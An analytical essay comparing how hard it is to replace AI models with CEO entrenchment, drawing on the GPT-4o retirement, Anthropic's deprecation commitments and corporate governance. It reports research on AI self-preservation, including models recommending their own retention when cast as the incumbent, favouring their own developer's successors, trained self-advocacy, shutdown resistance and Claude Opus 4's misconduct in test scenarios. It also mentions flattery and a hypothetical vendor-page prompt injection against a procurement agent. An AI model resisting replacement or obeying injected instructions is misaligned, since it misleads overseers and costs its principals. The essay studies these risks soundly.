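Shleifer and Vishny's model also includes reluctance. The board dismisses a CEO only when a successor would earn the company more than she does by some margin, and more lenient boards require a wider margin. This margin corresponds to E, overseer reluctance, in the replacement formula. Shleifer and Vishny guessed that it grows with company size, but Taylor later found hardly any reluctance among the largest companies.

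A CEO can also win the loyalty of people outside the boardroom. Suppose a company's best engineers accept low pay because they trust the CEO's promise to promote them. If the board dismisses her, some of them will leave, because another CEO might not honour the promise. Shleifer and Vishny give the real example of Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if its CEO, his friend Steve Ross, left the company.

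Loyalty to a CEO can be part of the switching cost or a source of reluctance, depending on who feels it. Spielberg's loyalty to Ross was part of the switching cost, because Warner's shareholders would have lost his films if he had left. A board member's friendship with Ross would count as reluctance, since shareholders would have lost nothing if the board member had ignored it.

The same argument weakens the evidence from CEO deaths. Graham and colleagues found that share prices do better after the death of a powerful CEO than after the death of an ordinary one, which suggests that shareholders were better off without the powerful CEOs. But when a CEO dies, the company probably keeps many of her relationships with staff and customers and stops paying her salary. If the board dismisses her, she can take those relationships with her. So the share price could rise when she dies even if dismissing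 her a year earlier would have lost shareholders money.

### GPT-4o returns, then retires

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025, it made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Some people lost working routines they had built around the model, and others felt they had lost a friend. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a Reddit user who wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression got 10,000 upvotes.

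OpenAI gave way within three days. On Sunday 10 August, its CEO, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o would come back and that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake. The company restored it only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave on 13 February. It said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to adapt and liked its warmth, that newer models now offered more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o spent 451 days as ChatGPT's default model and 641 days in ChatGPT in total, so the backlash kept it available for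 about six more months.

Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that activity peaked around the final retirement, so the protest was no quieter the second time. OpenAI retired the model anyway. By then nearly everyone had moved to a newer model, and OpenAI had given two weeks' notice, still well short of the 60 days that Anthropic promises its customers.

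OpenAI had caused much of that move itself by making the newer models the default, so subscribers who wanted GPT-4o after August had to select it. The 0.1% figure is therefore partly a result of the first attempt at removal, not an independent measure of how much people valued the model. It could also represent several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025.

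When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept a fixed November 2024 version available to developers who build software on its models, though on 17 February it removed the version that matched the later one in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users who lost access could switch to another model with a few clicks.

### What the protesters wanted

For Lai (2026), *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, two researchers read all 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, the first nine days of the protest, and marked each for themes. About 13% of the posts described practical dependence on the model, 27% described a personal attachment, and about 6% described both. One user, who had named the model Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

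Losing the choice seems to have angered people separately from losing the model. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were almost twice as likely as others to demand rights or fair treatment (27.7% against 14.9%). Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made such demands, though Lai treats this figure as only suggestive because there are so few posts. Talk of grief and friendship was hardly more common in posts about lost choice than in other posts.

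The posts come from only 381 accounts, and people who complain in public may exaggerate. Nearly 60% of the posts fitted none of the themes. Lai's study is therefore good evidence of what the protesters said but not of how ChatGPT's users in general felt.

Wu's larger collection has a similar limit, with 6,270 accounts posting about ten times each. Wu also used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a relationship with it, and 28% said nothing else could replace it. Only about 2% of the posts that could be sorted dealt mainly with alternatives, such as moving to another company's model. Lai suggests that this is because users saw their companion as part of OpenAI's service and so thought it couldn't move elsewhere, which would leave them no way to respond except to complain.

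### Whose reluctance it was

Most of this wasn't overseer reluctance as defined for boards. OpenAI served these users, and their broken routines and grief were real losses to them, as Spielberg's departure would have been to Warner's shareholders. Any weight OpenAI gave the protest beyond those losses counts as reluctance, for example because the complaints were embarrassing in the week of its biggest launch.

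That extra weight could well have been large. Thousands of users posted petitions and complaints within hours, according to Lai, but they were a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. OpenAI gave way within three days, probably before it could tell how many of the rest minded. This fits the argument in *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* that the people harmed by a shutdown are the ones who complain. But restoring the model was also easy, because OpenAI still had it and could offer it to subscribers as an extra option, so giving way made sense even if the reluctance was slight.

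Some people at OpenAI had concerns about GPT-4o besides its age. In April 2025, the company had reversed an update that made the model too flattering. When it launched GPT-5, it listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among the improvements. In November, a member of its technical staff wrote on X that GPT-4o was not well enough aligned and that he hoped it would soon be gone. OpenAI still kept offering GPT-4o for six months, though from September ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional.

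So the developer kept a model it had some safety concerns about because customers wanted it, and reduced the risk in the meantime. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who regards users' attachment to a model as a safety problem, because a model that is very good at responding to people's feelings can lead them to oppose its retirement.

### If more depended on the system

In both cases, a popular incumbent lasted some months longer and was then replaced. Both systems were also easier to remove than the ones that papers such as *Superintelligence Strategy* warn about.

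The Pentagon used Claude mostly as a chatbot on top of existing software. According to Kahn, it was not connected to weapons or anything else that could act in the real world. If it stopped, an analyst had to read more documents. But turning off a system that schedules a hospital's operations or balances a power grid by itself stops the work, and managing without it for seven months could cost many times the $20 million a month assumed above. The overseers would then have to keep using a system they distrusted until the successor was ready.

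Seven months was also possible only because other models were nearly ready. If no rival had been cleared for classified work, the Pentagon might have needed the 12 to 18 months that Saunders predicted. The staff who went back to Excel had used Claude for little more than a year and still knew how to do the work in Excel, but fewer of them might have known how after ten years.

Switching is also harder when governments share a system. Some of America's allies use Maven to exchange intelligence, so a change in one government's software can affect several others. If each had built its own procedures around the same model, most of the work of replacing it would fall to people who don't answer to the overseer who ordered the change.

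OpenAI's method of removal would also work less well for companies that build software on a model. OpenAI made a new model the default, waited until few people still used the old one, and then retired it. This suits a chat service, where each person can change models in a moment. When a company's software depends on a particular version, its engineers have to change the software before it can switch, and they have little reason to start until somebody sets a date. The developer would face a few large customers with contracts and lawyers, rather than many users who each mind a little.

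The people who protested GPT-4o's removal couldn't point to any service that would fail without it. A hospital or ministry that depended on an AI system could point to such a service, and its objection would be much harder to overrule, whether or not the people objecting liked the system.

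## Whether an AI without ambition can become entrenched

Being a CEO brings money, status and a company to run as they like, and a CEO who loses the job seldom gets another as good. So CEOs try to keep the job by bringing friends onto the board, choosing projects that only they can run and withholding bad news. An AI system draws no salary and has no career to protect. A sceptic could fairly object that the comparison leaves out the main reason CEOs are hard to remove.

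LaCroix (2026) states the sceptic's premise clearly in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. LaCroix argues that people bring their own values to any job and so can always come into conflict with their employer, whereas an artificial agent has no inherent values, and what people call its values are an objective that somebody programmed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that a human manager might prefer leisure, perks or a bigger empire to the owners' profit, but that an artificial agent has no such preferences.

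Two of the models that explain entrenchment in companies depend on the CEO's ambition. Hermalin and Weisbach's CEO uses her leverage to get friendlier directors because she wants to keep her job, and Shleifer and Vishny's CEO overspends on the railroad because she wants higher pay. If ambition explains most of what CEOs do with leverage, we might learn little from companies about an AI system that would never use its leverage.

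### Staying without trying to

Boards also keep some CEOs for reasons unrelated to the CEO's efforts to stay. The table lists five things that can keep an incumbent in place and what a wish to stay would add to each.

| What keeps the incumbent in place | How it can happen without a wish to stay | What a wish to stay would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is better than any successor | It does the work well | It undermines possible successors |
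| It is costly to replace | Staff build their work around it and forget how to manage without it | It steers them towards work that only it can do |
| Its overseers like it | Its training rewarded answers that people like | It flatters the people who will decide |
| It influences who oversees it | People who work well with it get promoted | It recommends overseers who would keep it |
| It controls what overseers know | They can't follow how it reaches its decisions | It hides evidence against itself |

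An AI can do good work and be hard to replace without ambition. The Pentagon took seven months to remove Claude, and no report blamed the model for the delay. An AI can also be liked without ambition. If a developer trains a model partly on users' ratings, and users rate flattering answers highly, the model will learn to flatter them whether or not it has any stake in its own future.

An AI system might end up with favorable overseers without wanting to stay, whereas Hermalin and Weisbach's CEO has to ask for the directors she wants. Suppose a hospital promotes the doctors who treat the most patients, and the doctors who rely on its AI diagnostic system treat more. After ten years, most of the committee that decides whether to renew the system's contract might be people who built their careers on it. Coles and colleagues count any director who joined after the CEO as co-opted, regardless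 of who proposed that director. By the same measure, almost the entire committee would be co-opted. Nobody has measured whether this happens with AI systems.

Overseers can also be poorly informed without anyone deceiving them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a hypothetical example of a manufacturer whose AI agent may reorder supplies, up to 50,000 rupees an order. One vendor's web page includes an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and pays 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review. The agent had nothing to gain, but the manufacturer could see only the orders, not the agent's reasoning or the vendor's instruction, which it would have rejected.

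LaCroix argues that in economics, competing interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for an agency problem. They aren't sufficient because a principal who could see everything the agent knew and did could write a contract that made him serve her anyway. They aren't necessary because an agent who wants exactly what his principal wants can still do something she would never have approved. A hardware chain's devoted buyer might order 5,000 snow shovels because of a weather forecast that the directors would have dismissed. In LaCroix's account, an AI system that brought no interests of its own can also have an objective that conflicts with its principal's, because the objective was imperfectly specified. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) likewise holds that divergence "does not require psychological self-interest", and adds that an agent can change after people have delegated work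 to it.

None of this is entrenchment yet, because a system that does the wrong thing gives its overseers a reason to replace it. They may well do so once they notice, and the manufacturer would presumably notice at the monthly review.

### What a wish to stay would add

An AI system that doesn't care whether it stays will not try to stop its overseers from paying for a second supplier, keeping some staff practised in the work or commissioning an outside audit. A CEO who wanted to stay might cancel the second supplier on the grounds of saving money and recommend an auditor she knew. The same precautions should therefore work better with an unambitious AI system than with a CEO, although overseers still have to take them early enough.

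A wish to stay could also make replacement dangerous. The earlier calculations assumed that ordering an untrustworthy system's replacement does not make it more likely to cause harm. For the organisation that depends little on its system, replacement costs $50 million, an untrustworthy incumbent would cause a loss of $1 billion, and the threshold is 5%. If half of all untrustworthy systems would cause that loss on learning of the order, before anyone could remove them, replacement would prevent only half the expected loss and the threshold would rise to 10%. If nine in ten would do so, the threshold would be 50%.

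The overseers could lower it again by removing the system without warning. Boards sometimes dismiss a CEO that way, but AI developers announce retirement dates weeks in advance so that customers can prepare.

### Why a goal might give a system a reason to stay

A system might act as if it wanted to stay even though nobody gave it that goal. The main argument for this is instrumental convergence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made prominent. It holds that some aims are useful for achieving almost any other aim, so agents with very different goals will tend to share them. Staying in operation is a common example, because a system can't keep a hospital's operations on time or win at chess once someone has switched it off. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that an agent has at least some power to pursue its goals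 while it is alive and none once it is dead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that manages a supply chain and keeps its options open because that is effective, without wanting power in the human sense.

This shows that staying would be useful to the system, but not that the system will try to stay. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad remarks that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he adds that an AI system's goals might likewise include respect for people's preferences, which could conflict with preserving itself. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a partly similar conclusion from decision theory. According to *The Veto Variable*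 (2026), he finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards preserving those desires and keeping its options open, but wouldn't necessarily do so.

Thorstad mostly argues against the claim that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree, but entrenchment requires much less than that. A hospital might keep a diagnostic system two years too long because the system's advice leaned slightly in its own favour. Gallow's argument does not rule out this kind of slight bias, though overseers could correct it by asking someone else.

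The instrumental convergence argument is usually about an AI being switched off, which is different from being replaced. If the scheduling system cares only that operations start on time, and its successor would be better at that, its goal gives it a reason to help with the handover. Thorstad describes a theorem by Elliott Thornley that covers both cases. It concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Under six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning, the agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen while the button stays unpressed, and try to get it pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen afterwards.

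So an AI without ambition can be expected to resist a successor that it thinks will do worse or pursue a different goal, and to welcome one that it thinks will do better at the same goal. A CEO also wants her own salary, and an abler successor doesn't make up for losing it. The remaining danger is that the incumbent AI overrates itself or has the wrong goal. An incumbent with the wrong goal would have the most reason to resist the successor its overseers most need, which is one with the right goal.

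### The same decision from both sides

Developers train their models to deny wanting to survive, so asking them whether they do proves little. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) had 23 models make the same decisions twice, with the same test scores each time. One prompt told the model that it was the system in use and that a possible replacement had scored better. The other told it that it was the replacement.

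A model that went only by the scores would give the same recommendation whether it was the old system or the new one. It could recommend keeping the old system, since a small improvement may not be worth the trouble of switching. Migliarini and colleagues counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was the old system, but replacing it when it was the new one. They call this the self-preservation rate.

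The experiment used 1,000 computer-generated decisions, each with scores on three to five well-known tests. The replacement was always better on average, by up to 5 percentage points and typically by about 2. The wording of the prompts varied so that the results wouldn't depend on a particular phrase. Thirteen of the 23 models reversed their recommendation in this way more than 40% of the time. The table shows a selection of the results.

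| Model | Self-preservation rate |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4 Fast (non-reasoning) | 77.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |

The lower figures are probably not noise. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would score 25%, but it would also vote against itself in both roles 25% of the time, and Migliarini and colleagues say this was extremely rare.

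The rate had no clear relation to how capable the model was, and it tripled between GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.2-Chat, two consecutive versions from one developer. An overseer therefore can't assume that a new version will show the behaviour as rarely as the last one did.

The models' reasons changed with their role. When a biased model was the system in use, it often cited switching costs, operational risks or its own proven reliability, none of which appeared in the scenario. It dismissed the same costs as negligible when it was the replacement, and called a small gain a critical competitive advantage. Switching costs are real, as the Pentagon found, and a sensible adviser would raise them, so an overseer who saw only the incumbent's answer could not easily tell that it was biased.

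To check that the incumbents weren't just being prudent, Migliarini and colleagues also had the models judge the decisions as outsiders, with two other systems as the options. The models' verdicts as judges consistently agreed with their recommendations as the replacement. Among the models with the highest rates, the verdicts agreed weakly or not at all with their recommendations as the system in use. This suggests that the reversals came mainly from incumbents resisting replacement.

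The results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b are less clear. When the gap in scores was small, the outside judge usually favored keeping the incumbent, but reversals were also most common then. In those cases, the replacement may have been overselling itself at least as much as the incumbent was resisting replacement.

A larger gap reduced the bias, and so did more time to reason. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at its highest. However, Migliarini and colleagues noticed that models that reasoned at length sometimes recognised they were being tested, so part of that improvement could be a response to the test itself.

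One variant tested six models in a scenario where the system in use was a known security risk that produced malicious or vulnerable code more often than its replacement. The models' rates ranged from 31% to 78%, and three scored higher than in the ordinary test. So a model could argue for keeping a system that the scenario described as dangerous.

### Loyalty to the product line

Migliarini and colleagues also gave some models their real names and published test scores. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the system in use, it accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89% of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, although Claude had the stronger scores. GPT-5.1 accepted GPT-5.2 68% of the time and accepted other companies' models less often, giving reasons such as compatibility.

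The results of the ordinary test were consistent with this. When the prompt described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the system in use, the rate for one Qwen model fell from 77% to 68%, and for its reasoning version from 33% to 17%. When the prompt mentioned a competitor, both rates rose by about 5 percentage points.

This is roughly what instrumental convergence would predict of a system that cared about its goals and expected its successor to share them. The models could equally have picked it up from text about product families, and Migliarini and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. Either way, it is bad for overseers who suspect a fault in the developer's methods, because the incumbent would recommend the successor most likely to have the same fault.

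Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem. It agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, between 51% and 100% of the time, even by models with lower scores. GPT-5, for example, scored 68.6% on a test of graduate-level science where Claude scored 83.4%. Claude's low rate in the main test may therefore reflect deference more than good judgment. Agreeing so readily makes it a poor adviser, but it would also make it the easiest incumbent in the group to remove.

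### How far the test goes

The models were mostly playing a role, arguing for keeping a system when the prompt said they were that system and for replacing it when the prompt said they were the proposed replacement. A real wish to stay would presumably concern the model itself, not a fictional system with made-up scores. Migliarini and colleagues say that their measure captures what models choose but not why, and that models might behave differently in real use.

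Still, a hospital's diagnostic system really is the system in use. If saying so in its instructions is enough to make it argue for its own retention, the hospital gets bad advice whatever the reason. The advice is fairly easy to improve. Telling the Qwen model to accept replacement cut its rate from 77% to 32%, and its reasoning version's from 33% to 3%. An overseer could also avoid telling the model which system it is, as the outside-judge version did, or not ask the incumbent at all, just as boards don't usually ask a CEO whether they should replace her.

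The models in the test are also no longer the newest. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested later models in *ShutdownMod* and found that few responses went against a request to shut down. Those that did often cited unfinished work or doubts about whether the request was genuine. Earlier studies reported much higher rates for some models, but those models may have been following conflicting instructions. Thorstad cites work by Google DeepMind researchers in which the resistance disappeared when the instructions explained how to shut down, and also when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that eight models sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown without being asked.

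Training can produce entrenching behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models deliberately trained to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. In one conversation, a user repeatedly asked such a model for a short note about a technical incident. The model recommended keeping itself available through a planned migration, on the grounds that it had learned a lot from earlier troubleshooting and the transition was risky. A second model, which graded the conversation, found clear self-advocacy but no refusal or deception, and the same recommendation from a human contractor would have looked like ordinary advice.

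It is harder to establish whether models have wishes apart from such training. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. They found stable preferences, which were stronger in more capable models. Some, such as a preference for leisure, didn't seem to follow from what the models had been trained to do. That counts against the flat claim that an AI wants nothing, since leisure is first on the list of things a human manager might want and an AI supposedly doesn't. But preferring some tasks to others is very different from wanting to keep the job. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) also warns that such findings may depend partly on the format of the questions. It cites a 2025 study that found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of the model and subject combinations it tested.

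### What Anthropic promises retiring models

Anthropic has taken practical steps in case a model has such a wish. In November 2025, it published *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, which promises to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also promises to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences it has about future models, though it doesn't promise to act on them.

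Anthropic gives several reasons: users miss particular models, researchers want to study old ones, and models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which it calls the most speculative reason. The first reason on its list is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced being replaced, especially by a model that didn't share its values, and it resorted to misconduct when the scenario left it no other means. Anthropic hopes models will do this less if they lose less by being retired.

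In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who had become attached to a model, and Anthropic did both.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, has kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers. When Anthropic interviewed it, the model expressed an interest in sharing its "musings and reflections", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter with weekly essays for at least three months. Staff read the essays before posting them but don't edit them. Anthropic admits that interviews are an imperfect way to learn what a model prefers, because the answers can depend on the context and on how much the model trusts the interviewer.

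Opus 3 is something like a retired CEO who keeps an office and a column in the staff magazine. Anthropic says it gave the model this special treatment partly because people inside and outside the company are fond of it. The people inside are its overseers, so this is a documented case of overseers being fond of an incumbent. But they retired it anyway, and newer models had long since taken over most of its work. Making the concession for only one model was also cheap. Anthropic says the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it keeps available, and it doesn't promise other models the same treatment.

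Keeping the weights may also make overseers more willing to replace a model, because they can reverse the decision if it turns out badly. A board that dismisses a CEO can rarely get her back on the old terms. But being able to reverse a decision can also weaken it. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within three days, which would have been impossible if it had deleted the model.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, accepts most of Anthropic's reasons for preserving model weights in *On model weight preservation*, but not the one about safety. He argues that if a company has to choose its policies so as not to provoke an AI into dangerous behaviour, it should never have deployed that AI. This seems right as a standard for releasing models. It is less useful to a company that has already released such a model, or that can't tell from its tests whether it has one. For that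 company, a promise that costs almost nothing may be worth making in case it has made a mistake.

His other objection is more practical. Suppose Anthropic discovers, months after release, that a model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Anthropic might then have to delete the stored weights, because someone could steal them or an AI could copy them out. Häggström thinks this is plausible enough that the company shouldn't have made the promise. A reader of his essay proposed keeping such a model offline in a high-security facility for researchers to study, perhaps with a date for permanent deletion.

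### Job protection in return for candour

Companies have a related reason to give CEOs some security. Ferreira and Li's *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026) builds on a 2007 model by Adams and Ferreira in which a CEO must tell the board about a problem before it can advise her. Asking for help suggests that she isn't very able, which makes the board more likely to replace her. If the board is too strict, she will keep quiet.

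In an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Ferreira wrote that "Some degree of CEO entrenchment is the price firms pay for information." Suppose a CEO can't tell whether a proposed takeover is a good idea, but her directors could. With their advice, the company would gain $20 million, and she would earn a $1 million bonus. Keeping her job is worth $5 million to her. If asking raises her chance of dismissal by 30 percentage points, she loses $1.5 million on average, which is more than the bonus, so she doesn't ask. If the directors can convince her that it would rise by only 10 points, she loses $500,000 on average, so she asks. The shareholders get the $20 million, but the board will sometimes keep her when a better CEO is available.

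(Ferreira and Li's main result is about CEOs who use AI. A CEO who can ask an AI system privately has less need of her directors, so the company has to make the board friendlier still to keep her talking to them. In their model, AI therefore entrenches human CEOs.)

This qualifies the earlier conclusion that overseers who are reluctant to replace a model probably get nothing in return, because they might get candour. A model that acts as though it wants to continue, and expects to be deleted if it admits a fault, has a reason to hide the fault. A promise to keep its weights would weaken that reason. This is also a much better deal than boards get, because Anthropic protects the model from deletion but not from replacement, so overseers keep their full power to replace it on schedule.

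The bargain would work only if the model behaved as if it cared about its weights, and if it also believed the promise. Nobody has shown either. Overseers can also test a model for faults. Training a model to be honest about its faults whatever the consequences would be better still, if developers could be sure they had succeeded.

Häggström's example is also the hardest case for the bargain. A developer would most want a model to be candid about a dangerous ability that the tests had missed, but such an ability would also give the developer the strongest reason to delete the weights. If the promise has an exception for extreme danger, a model that wanted to continue would have little reason to reveal the ability. Without an exception, the developer must keep the dangerous weights secure for as long as the company lasts.

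## Who can step in when overseers do not act

If a board keeps a CEO it ought to replace, the shareholders can act without it. The people overseeing an AI system may also fail to act. A backstop is a party that can act when the overseers don't.

### Four ways around a board

Shareholders can vote out the directors who protect a CEO, but they seldom do. Directors of large American companies usually stand unopposed and win well over 90% of the votes. At many companies, a director who falls short of a majority has to offer to resign, but the other directors decide whether to accept. A big protest vote can still push the board to act. In 2004, about 43% of the votes at Disney's annual meeting went against Michael Eisner, who was both CEO and chair. He kept his seat, but the directors made someone else chair that evening, and he left the company the following year.

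An activist investor buys a small stake in a company and presses it to change. If the directors refuse, the activist can start a proxy fight by nominating rival candidates and asking the other shareholders to elect them.

A hostile bidder makes an offer to the shareholders over the board's objections. Suppose a badly run company's shares trade at $60 and would be worth $100 under a better CEO. The bidder can pay $80, replace the board and the CEO, and make $20 a share. A shareholder with 200 shares has no such incentive to find out whether the CEO is good.

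Courts are the weakest of the four at removing a CEO. Shareholders can sue directors, but American judges rarely second-guess a business decision unless the directors had a conflict of interest. Regulators sometimes achieve more. In September 2018, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Elon Musk over his tweets about taking Tesla private and asked a court to bar him from running any public company. They settled two days later, and Musk gave up his role as chairman for three years but stayed on as CEO.

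### CEO exits after activist campaigns

In 2025, 32 American CEOs resigned within a year of the start of an activist campaign, up from 27 in 2024 and 24 in 2023 (Herbst-Bayliss (2026), *Activist investors set record number of campaigns in 2025, Barclays data shows*). *2025 Review of Shareholder Activism* (Rossman, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 32 is the most the bank Barclays has counted.

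Some CEOs who leave after activist shareholders target their companies would have left anyway. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Review of Shareholder Activism*, 20% of the companies that activists targeted over two years lost their CEO within a year, compared with an average of 12%. The 8-point difference probably overstates the activists' effect, because they pick companies that are doing badly, where CEOs leave more often. But it leaves out the CEOs whom boards replaced early to head off a campaign.

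Activists evidently fill very little of the gap between the number of CEOs that boards dismiss and the number that shareholders would want dismissed. If boards dismiss 2% of CEOs a year, that is about 80 across the roughly 4,000 listed companies in the United States. Taylor estimates that shareholders would want 13%, which would be 520. Barclays counted 141 American activist campaigns in 2025. If 8% of them removed a CEO who would otherwise have stayed, they removed about 11. The comparison is rough because Taylor's figures come from large companies.

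Activist investors also seldom ask for the CEO's removal. Lawyers and advisers find a fight over removal complicated, and Cooley's *Shareholder Activism* reports that pressure on the CEO more often comes after the campaign. In 18% of recent American campaigns, the CEO had already changed before the activist arrived. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2025 Shareholder Activism Trends and What to Expect in 2026* (2026) reports that activists won over 90% of their American board seats in 2025 through settlements, and that a significant number of those settlements quickly led to the CEO's resignation, whether or not the activist had targeted the CEO.

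Activist campaigns now rarely reach a shareholder vote. Reuters' *Activist investors make bigger push for campaigns in H1, seek more M&A* (2026) counts 136 campaigns worldwide in the first half of 2026, of which only two proxy fights went to a final vote. Boards presumably settle because they expect to lose, so the prospect of a vote influences them even when none is held.

Activists mostly look for companies with poor returns, but the hardware chain's CEO has doubled sales. A short seller is the outsider with a reason to check her inventory, because short sellers borrow shares, sell them and profit if the price falls. In September 2020, the short seller Hindenburg Research accused the truck maker Nikola of deceiving investors, and Nikola's founder and executive chairman resigned ten days later.

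### Owners who can't or won't remove a CEO

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta, but most of his shares have ten votes each, which gives him about 61% of the total. Nobody can outvote him, so Meta's directors owe their seats to the CEO they oversee. (Meta is also a large AI developer.)

Boards can defend themselves against hostile bidders with a poison pill. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and its pill takes effect when a bidder acquires 15 million of them. Every other shareholder may then buy one new share at half price for each share they hold. If they all do, the company has 185 million shares, and the bidder's stake drops from 15% to about 8%. A staggered board, where only a third of the directors are up for election each year, slows a takeover further, since a bidder must win two annual elections to get a majority. Directors can use either defence to bargain for a higher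 price, or to keep a CEO they like.

Ownership has also moved to investors with little reason to intervene. Rossman and colleagues point out that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are the top shareholders across the S&P 500 and the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies. If an index fund dislikes a CEO, it can't sell the company's shares in response, and it gains little from studying one company among thousands.

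Shareholders sometimes consider the alternative and side with the incumbent. In 2025, Tesla's board proposed a plan that could give Musk about 12% more of the company over ten years, worth up to roughly $1 trillion, if Tesla reached a market value of $8.5 trillion and met a set of business targets. Robyn Denholm, the chair, warned shareholders that Musk might leave if they refused. ISS and Glass Lewis, the two main firms that advise investors on how to vote, recommended against the plan. On 6 November, shareholders approved it with more than 75% of the vote.

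Musk could vote his own stake of about 15%, but those votes didn't decide the outcome. If holders of 70% of the shares voted, about two-thirds of the other votes still supported him.

This is the bargain in Hermalin and Weisbach's model, but here the shareholders agreed to it themselves. Musk isn't entrenched if they were right that no available successor would do nearly as well. To earn the last two instalments of the plan, he has to help develop a framework for choosing the next CEO. Tesla would then be paying him to make himself easier to replace, while also giving him a say in how his successor is chosen.

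An earlier Tesla pay plan shows how slow courts can be. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares, sued over it in 2018. A Delaware judge struck it down in January 2024, finding that Musk had controlled the process. That June, shareholders approved the plan again and moved Tesla's legal home to Texas. Tesla later required anyone bringing such a suit there to own 3% of its shares, a stake worth tens of billions of dollars. Delaware's supreme court restored the plan in December 2025.

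### How Sam Altman got his job back

OpenAI's investors had no vote in 2023. A non-profit board controlled the company, and its duty was to the mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to the investors. On 17 November, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Investors and staff had other ways to put pressure on the board. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who followed him. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Within five days of the dismissal, the board agreed to bring him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

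The staff and investors may have corrected a mistake by the directors, as a backstop should. But if the directors had a good reason to think Altman unsafe in the job, the staff and investors defeated the only overseers whose duty was to act on it. Outsiders couldn't tell which had happened because the directors had explained so little. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that an outside law firm had found nothing in Altman's conduct that required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

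Altman's leverage came largely from being able to take the staff with him. An AI model can't do that, because the developer keeps the weights. But a board that retired its best-selling model over a safety concern would cost employees and investors money, as dismissing Altman did. Employees could then threaten to leave, and investors could threaten to stop funding the company.

### Customers, rivals and courts

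An unhappy shareholder can only sell or try to outvote the others. A hospital can stop using an AI system in its own wards without getting anyone's agreement or proving that the system is at fault. It can usually find a close substitute, because the lead among top models changes every few weeks.

Each customer sees only its own results. If a model gives subtly bad advice in one of every 50,000 cases, a hospital with 10,000 cases a year would expect to see one such error every five years, and would probably attribute it to chance. Rivals would gain from exposing a fault, as a short seller would, but they can see only the model's public behaviour, and they would also gain from exposing faults that don't matter.

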